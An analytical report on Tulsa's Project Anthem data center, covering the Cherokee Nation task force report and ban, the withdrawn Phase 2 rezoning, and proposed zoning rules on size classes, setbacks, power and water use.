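Project Anthem's failed attempt to change the noise ordinance first drew Laura Bellis's attention to data centers. She told Orr it was a "big flag" that the project could affect people living nearby.

The Tulsa Flyer obtained the City Hall memos but did not report the wording of the requests or the reasons for the denial, so it is unclear how much extra noise, if any, the developer wanted to make.

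It may have wanted a fixed decibel limit. In August 2024, the Tulsa City Council amended the general noise ordinance to protect "a reasonable person of normal sensitivities" and to apply at any hour. The council's summary does not connect that change to Project Anthem, but a company that runs fans around the clock might prefer a decibel limit it can design for over a test based on how a reasonable neighbor would react. Bengel remembers officials proposing a specific level, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

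Planning officials had been assured that the first big data center would have no off-site impacts, and in November 2024 the council classified data centers as low-impact. That assurance is hard to reconcile with the developer's request if both concerned everyday operation, but easier if the developer was asking about construction or emergency generators, since the low-impact category concerns only normal operations.

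Bellis was right to ask questions. The city had relied on an assurance from people who wanted approval, so it had reason to seek independent evidence. A noise study could predict levels at the nearest homes with the fans at full speed and again with the generators running. The local coverage does not mention one for Project Anthem.

### The Cherokee Nation's study

Bellis had hoped that a Cherokee Nation study would help show how many data centers the region could support. In February 2026, Principal Chief Chuck Hoskin Jr. set up a nine-member task force of officials and advisers from the Nation's government and businesses. Its report is dated June 30 and came out in August.

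The task force met formally over three months, reviewed published research, spoke to outside groups and surveyed Cherokee citizens. It did not take its own measurements at data centers. It found that data centers can affect energy, water, air quality and noise, and that the effects vary so much that each project needs its own assessment. Tulsa councilor Anthony Archie has since argued for the same case-by-case approach, according to the Tulsa Flyer.

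The report does not estimate how many data centers the region's water and power could support, but it explains why the question is regional. Property tax goes to the places that host a data center, while a utility's rates apply across its whole territory. A Cherokee household served by PSO could therefore pay more for electricity because of a data center in another county, without benefiting from that data center's property tax.

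The task force cites a Brookings Institution analysis that found state incentives were worth only about 2 percent of construction investment for hyperscale centers, and that companies chose locations mainly for power, land and fiber-optic connections. This suggests Meta might have come without a tax break. But Tulsa's incentive was local and far larger, at $204 million in forgone tax, or about a fifth of the announced investment.

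The report is a useful survey of the research, but some details are unreliable. It describes Phase 2 of Project Anthem as approved, although the council had never rezoned the land. It also estimates that a data center with its own gas generators would emit 228 million pounds of carbon dioxide a year, compared with 382 million for one using the grid. The lower figure is wrong because it halves emissions twice to account for running at half capacity. Halving them once gives 456 million pounds, so on-site gas would emit more carbon dioxide than the grid.

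The task force recommended that the Nation form a permanent advisory committee, monitor projects and press companies for early consultation. It also encouraged local governments to negotiate binding agreements on hiring, infrastructure costs and public reporting of water and electricity use. A reporting agreement would have supplied most of the figures missing for Project Anthem.

### What Cherokee citizens thought

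The survey received 1,593 responses. Sixty-four percent of respondents did not support building hyperscale data centers within the Cherokee Nation Reservation, 14 percent did and 22 percent were unsure. The task force ran the survey through the Gadugi portal, the Nation's online service for citizens. The task force does not describe drawing a random sample, so the results reflect portal users who chose to answer.

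That makes the survey weak evidence of what Cherokee citizens in general think, though it is better than the count of emails about Phase 2 because it let people say they were unsure, and more than a fifth of respondents did. Support among all citizens could easily be several points higher or lower than 14 percent, but respondents would have to be very unrepresentative for a majority of citizens to be in favor.

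The task force emphasized that 73 percent of respondents had used generative AI, which it saw as a "clear disconnect" from their opposition to data centers. But a person can use AI and still think that a reservation with limited water is the wrong place for a data center.

### What the ban covers

Hoskin responded to the report by banning hyperscale data centers on tribally owned land and on trust land, which the federal government holds for the tribe. The ban does not cover other land on the reservation, KJRH reported in August. On that land, the Nation will consider supporting a project only if the developer consults it and involves the community, according to Anadisgoi, the Nation's news outlet.

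The ban does not legally apply to the Project Anthem site. The land is private, and the task force places Meta's data center "outside of but near to" the reservation. The survey question did not cover the data center for the same reason. The ban also does not stop Project Clydesdale or Claremore's Project Mustang, which are inside the reservation, because neither is on tribal land.

The Nation can still lobby state officials, take part in the Corporation Commission's work on House Bill 2992 and press Meta for information, but Meta can build and operate Project Anthem without the Nation's consent.

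## Where data centers may be built: the Phase 2 rezoning and the new zoning rules

The Cherokee Nation's ban covers only tribal land. Tulsa has to regulate data centers on land that other people own, mainly through zoning. In 2026 the city had to decide whether Project Anthem could expand onto land set aside for homes, and where any future data center should go.

### The request for another 375 acres

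For Phase 2, the developer needed the city to change both its land-use plan and its zoning. The plan describes what the city wants each area to become, and zoning controls what an owner may build there now. The plan marked the Phase 2 land, near East 11th Street and South 193rd East Avenue, as "Neighborhood", for future houses, small businesses and parks. Orr reported that the developer asked the city to change this to "Employment" and to rezone the land for industry.

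Planning staff recommended denying both requests. According to the Tulsa Flyer, they found "insufficient justifications for the proposal." Nathan Foster, the city's principal planner, said industry was inconsistent with the Neighborhood designation. Staff also argued that the change would effectively cut off residential growth in the rest of the district.

At four houses an acre, a common suburban density, 375 acres could hold 1,500 homes, although the plan's parks and shops would lower that number. The concern about the rest of the district is harder to assess. Some builders and buyers would avoid land beside a data center, but Bob Townsend bought his property across from Phase 1 after the city approved that phase.

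None of the staff's reported reasons concerned water, electricity or noise. The same objections would have applied to a factory, so the case is weak evidence of whether Tulsa's data center rules were adequate. The city could refuse Phase 2 because the land was agricultural and the plan called for homes there. The Phase 1 land had also been agricultural, but it was in an area that city leaders had long wanted for industry.

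Responding to the staff's criticism, Lou Reynolds, the developer's attorney, said he had asked for data and maps to justify the change. He would probably have had to show that Tulsa needed more industrial land there or did not need the land for housing. Phase 1 had left most of the Fair Oaks industrial park free, so the need for more industrial land would have been hard to show unless much of the remaining land was unsuitable.

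On March 18 the planning commission unanimously gave Reynolds until April 1. Bobby Ross, a resident, objected that two more weeks would not change how people felt. Ross was probably right about his neighbors, but Reynolds mainly needed to persuade the planners and the commission.

### The withdrawal

On March 30, two days before the new hearing, the city confirmed that the developer had withdrawn its request. A city spokesperson told KJRH that the company was exploring options and that Phase 2 was still possible.

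The staff's recommendation is a more likely reason for the withdrawal than the moratorium, which exempted Phase 2. KRMG's *Company behind Project Anthem data center withdraws Phase 2 rezoning request* attributed the exemption to the city's earlier approval of the project, but the city had approved only Phase 1.

The developer may also have wanted to avoid a public defeat. The hearing was set for April 1, less than three weeks before Meta announced that it owned the project, and a recommendation against the expansion would have been awkward. Local reports give no reason for the withdrawal, so this is speculation.

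Withdrawing can also make it easier to reapply. Many cities make a developer wait before resubmitting a request that the council has denied, and neither the planning commission nor the council had voted on the merits of this request. There was no sign of a new application by early December 2026.

Beale Infrastructure withdrew its rezoning request in Coweta on the same day, but nothing besides the date links the two decisions.

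### A larger plan for Fair Oaks

Another proposal besides Phase 2 could have opened more of the area to data centers. On March 11, the day of the moratorium's first reading, Reynolds also presented a master plan for a mixed-use community at Fair Oaks, with town centers, about 1,200 acres of open space and room for tens of thousands of homes. The main account is Citizen Portal's *Council advances large Fair Oaks master plan* (2026), an automated summary that gets two councilors' names wrong, so its details need checking against the meeting video.

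According to the summary, planning staff said roughly 2,400 acres in the plan could go to business and industry. That is more than six times the size of Phase 2. Data centers would not necessarily take much of it, but residents asked whether large ones might be built, and where. The applicants proposed a 250-foot setback for data centers, and Reynolds promised further language on data centers before the second reading.

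The council voted to advance the plan, with Bellis and Dutton opposed. Lori Decter Wright added an amendment that made the plan's use categories and definitions subject to future changes in the zoning code. If the final version includes the amendment, it could matter more than the withdrawal of Phase 2, because without it the owners could argue that the plan preserved their right to build under the 2024 definition.

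Residents also complained that the application lacked studies of traffic, water and wastewater. Staff and the applicant replied that such studies usually come later, when the owner divides the land or applies for permits. That order works less well for a data center than it might for a neighborhood whose buildings haven't been designed yet. By the time the city learns how much water and power the data center needs, the council may no longer have a vote on the land use.

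### The planning office's first report

The first report from the planning office, which the Tulsa Flyer obtained in August, suggested dividing data centers into three classes: small (up to 20,000 square feet), medium (20,000 to 100,000), and large (more than 100,000). Data centers under 5,000 square feet could still go in certain office and commercial spaces.

Large data centers could be built only in industrial zones meant for activities with moderate to substantial harmful effects. An owner of light industrial land could therefore no longer build one by right, and would first need the council to rezone the land.

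That answers the question Decter Wright raised in March about what say the city would have, but only for light industrial land. If the new code allowed large data centers by right in heavier industrial zones, the council would still have no vote on projects there.

The proposal could also push data centers toward the neighborhoods Dutton wanted to protect. If most of Tulsa's heavier industrial land is near poorer neighborhoods, banning large data centers elsewhere would concentrate them near those neighborhoods. The council should see a map of the eligible land, with the setbacks drawn in, before it votes.

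A developer could try to avoid the 100,000-square-foot limit by splitting 2 million square feet into 21 buildings of about 95,000 square feet each and describing each one as medium. The definition that Miller quoted in her February memo covers "a facility or facilities", which gives the city some basis for counting the buildings together. A rule stating that the limit applies to the whole site, including later phases, would be safer.

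Phase 1's land is zoned light industrial, which would be the wrong zone for a data center under the proposed rules. Cities normally let a lawful use continue after the rules change, but they often restrict its expansion. The new code's treatment of additions to existing data centers would therefore matter to Meta even if it never revives Phase 2.

### What a 1,500-foot setback would do

The planning office also suggested changing the setback from 250 feet to 1,500, according to the Flyer. The 250 feet may not be an existing requirement, though the wording suggests it is. The title of the City of Tulsa's *Ordinance ZCA-31* (2024), which added data centers to the code, lists no setback for them, and the Fair Oaks applicants offered 250 feet as an addition. The office may have meant a range, with small data centers 250 feet from homes and large ones up to 1,500.

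Under either reading, a large data center could face a 1,500-foot setback, which would severely reduce the land available for buildings. A square tract of 340 acres, the size of Phase 1, is about 3,850 feet on each side. The table shows how much of that tract would remain for buildings if homes stood along one or more of its boundaries.

| Sides lined with homes | Buildable acres, 250-foot setback | Buildable acres, 1,500-foot setback |
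|---|---|---|
| One | 318 | 208 |
| Two, meeting at a corner | 297 | 127 |
| Three | 277 | 46 |
| Four | 257 | 17 |

A single-story building of 2 million square feet covers about 46 acres. With homes on three sides, it would fill all the buildable land. With homes on four sides, the developer would need to build three stories and still have little room for anything else within the setback line.

A single house at the middle of a boundary would rule out a half-circle of about 81 acres under a 1,500-foot setback, compared with about 2 acres under a 250-foot setback.

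Developers could respond by buying more land. If homes surrounded the site, a square, one-story building of 2 million square feet would need about 84 acres with the shorter setback and 447 with the longer one. The owner could use some of the extra land for ponds or parking, or leave it as farmland. Still, the rule would favor companies that can afford very large sites, and could make more land unavailable for housing than the data center itself needs.

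These calculations assume that the city measures setbacks from the building. The Flyer described a setback as the distance between a data center and a protected use, but "data center" could mean the building or the whole property. If it means the property, one house across the road would disqualify all 340 acres, unless the owner could split off a strip of land as a buffer.

Other cities have proposed both methods. The City of Fort Worth's *Data Centers* proposes setting buildings back 250 feet from residential districts and uses. The City of Tucson's *Draft Redline Code Amendment Large-Scale Data Centers* would require the site to be at least 2,640 feet (half a mile) from most urban housing and from schools. A 1,500-foot setback measured from the building would be much stricter than Fort Worth's and much looser than Tucson's.

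Much of a data center's noise comes from fans and generators that may stand outside the building. If the setback were measured only from the building, a developer could put the loudest machines between the building and the nearest house. The city could prevent this by measuring from the building or piece of mechanical equipment closest to the house.

A single machine outdoors would be about 16 decibels quieter at 1,500 feet than at 250, and most people would hear it as roughly a third as loud. A developer might get the same reduction with quieter fans and a good barrier, but would still have to build just as far away under a fixed setback. A noise limit would allow that developer to build closer, though it is harder to enforce in advance.

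A setback for data centers also does not stop developers from building homes near them. The Phase 2 land lies just west of Phase 1, and the city's plan has called for houses there. Some could be built within 1,500 feet of Meta's buildings even if the council adopts the longer setback for future projects. To prevent this, the city would also have to limit new housing near existing data centers, and landowners there could fairly object.

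### Counting electricity and water

Bellis wanted the rules to count water and electricity as well as floor area. Floor area has the advantages that anyone can check it on a building plan and that it changes only if the owner builds more. Electricity use can rise in the same building when the owner replaces old servers with denser ones.

But two buildings of the same size can draw very different amounts of power from the grid. A 90,000-square-foot data center would count as medium under the proposal. At 50 watts per square foot, it would draw 4.5 megawatts. At 500 watts per square foot, a density that AI equipment can reach, it would draw 45 megawatts. By the Cherokee Nation's figures, a data center at the higher density would use as much electricity as about 20,000 Tulsa homes.

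A project can use a lot of power without building a new campus. According to *Oklahoma Moratoria*, the proposed warehouse conversion in Pawhuska would have drawn 8 to 10 megawatts. If the warehouse was smaller than 100,000 square feet, it would not count as large under Tulsa's proposed classes.

In May, Oklahoma City amended its moratorium to let companies build or expand data centers that use less than 75 megawatts of electricity, according to KGOU's *After pausing data center development, OKC city council adds exemptions* (2026). House Bill 2992, the state law on electricity costs, uses the same threshold. A shared threshold is practical because developers have to calculate a project's load for the utility anyway.

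For zoning, 75 megawatts seems too high to be the only test. That much power could supply about 33,600 Tulsa homes, and a data center just below the limit could still have many noisy fans and generators. The 45-megawatt building in the example and the Pawhuska project would both have fallen below Oklahoma City's threshold. The threshold also gives developers a reason to ask for 74 megawatts and apply for more later.

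According to the City of Tucson's *Large Scale Data Centers Code Amendment Fact Sheet* (2026), the mayor and council must also approve a water conservation plan for any project that expects to average about 7.48 million gallons a month or more (about 246,000 gallons a day). The city proposed banning smaller users from cooling with drinking water.

By the usual benchmark, a 100-megawatt data center with evaporative cooling would use more than twice Tucson's threshold. The same center would fall below it with a closed-loop system that used 70 percent less water. A water threshold therefore gives companies a reason to choose cooling systems that use less water, which a floor-area limit does not. Tucson is in a desert, so Tulsa might reasonably choose different numbers. A threshold based on a monthly average could also miss a center that uses most of its water on a few hot days, as Project Anthem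 may do, so Tulsa would do better to ask for peak daily demand too.

Tulsa could classify a data center as large if it exceeded any one of three limits, on floor area, electricity use or water use, and require the owner to report again before using more electricity or water. This would also force companies to disclose figures they have often kept private. The main drawback would be extra work for the planning office, which would need help from the utilities to check the numbers.

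### Reviewing each project

Councilor Anthony Archie wanted the planning office to evaluate each application separately. This would let planners consider important features of a site that size classes leave out, such as whether a hill blocks the noise or a nearby water main has spare capacity, provided that the developer supplies the information before the decision.

Tucson combines this approach with fixed standards. The City of Tucson's *Regulations for Large-Scale Data Centers* (2026), which took effect on September 4, require large data centers to go through the city's existing review process for planned developments. They also set minimum separation distances and a 50-foot height limit, so developers know some of the requirements in advance.

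Combining fixed standards with review seems better for Tulsa than review alone. If the city decided every case without fixed standards, companies would struggle to predict the outcome, and residents would have to keep taking time off to argue the same issues. Councilors would also face more pressure to make exceptions for a company that promised jobs or grants. Fixed standards would reduce these problems for large projects, and small data centers could continue without a hearing.

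The planning office's proposal would already subject some projects to individual review, because developers with light industrial land would need a rezoning. But once the council approves a rezoning, the owner can usually build anything the new zone allows. A company might get heavier industrial zoning for a quiet data center, then sell the land to someone who wants to build a noisy factory. A planned development, or some other approval tied to the project, would avoid this.

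### Bengel's objection to rules for one industry

Bengel wanted the city to be "fair across the board" instead of singling out data centers. But zoning codes routinely distinguish between industries, and Tulsa's code already listed data centers as a separate use. Moving them out of the low-impact category would be fair if other industries with similar effects faced similar rules.

His objection is stronger against the size classes and the longer setback. A quiet data center of 101,000 square feet would have to go in a heavier industrial zone, while a louder one of 99,000 square feet might not. If a factory with the same noise and traffic could stand much closer to homes, the city should be able to explain the difference.

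Data centers run day and night, and a big one can draw far more power than most factories. Those facts might justify a limit on floor area, but they more strongly support limits on noise and power.

Fort Worth's proposal is a clearer case of targeting because it would ban cryptocurrency mining outright, although a crypto mine and an AI data center can make similar demands on the grid. Tulsa's planning office suggested no such ban and would still allow large data centers, but in fewer places.

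### The extension into 2027

The planning office had more reports due before the end of the year, so its first numbers may have changed. Bellis told the Flyer in August that the work might be finished by the end of the year and that the council could extend the moratorium if it needed more information.

On December 2 Tomlinson still described an extension as likely, with the new rules expected by March 31, 2027. An extension from December 31 to that date would last 90 days, as long as the pause Lakin had proposed when he argued that the council could always "extend it another time".

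The moratorium itself may last longer than that. According to the headline on Tomlinson's article, it will continue "through 2027", which would normally mean until December 31. The two dates are compatible if the council extends it for a full year but keeps the provision that ends it when the new rules pass.

A later end date would be safer. If the final recommendations arrived at the end of November, the planning commission and the council would have about four months to agree on size classes, industrial zones and setbacks. They could finish in that time, but a dispute over any of these issues could easily take the work past March. However, a later date would put less pressure on the city to finish.

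If the council let the moratorium lapse on December 31 and adopted the new zoning rules on March 31, companies would have three months to apply under the 2024 code.

Oklahoma City and Broken Arrow, which both extended their pauses in November, were also seeking outside advice. Oklahoma City planned to work with a consultant (Fieldcamp, 2026, *City Council extends pause on new data centers through end of 2027*), and the Tulsa Flyer reported in August that Broken Arrow was hiring an expert to advise its committee. Tulsa's planning office could benefit from similar help.

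The timing of a new application could also affect Phase 2. If the developer applied again before the new rules passed, it would face the same conflict with the city's plan for housing. If it applied afterward, it would still face that conflict, but it would probably also need heavier industrial zoning and might have to keep its buildings 1,500 feet from homes. Staff who opposed industry on land meant for houses would have even more reason to oppose heavy industry there.
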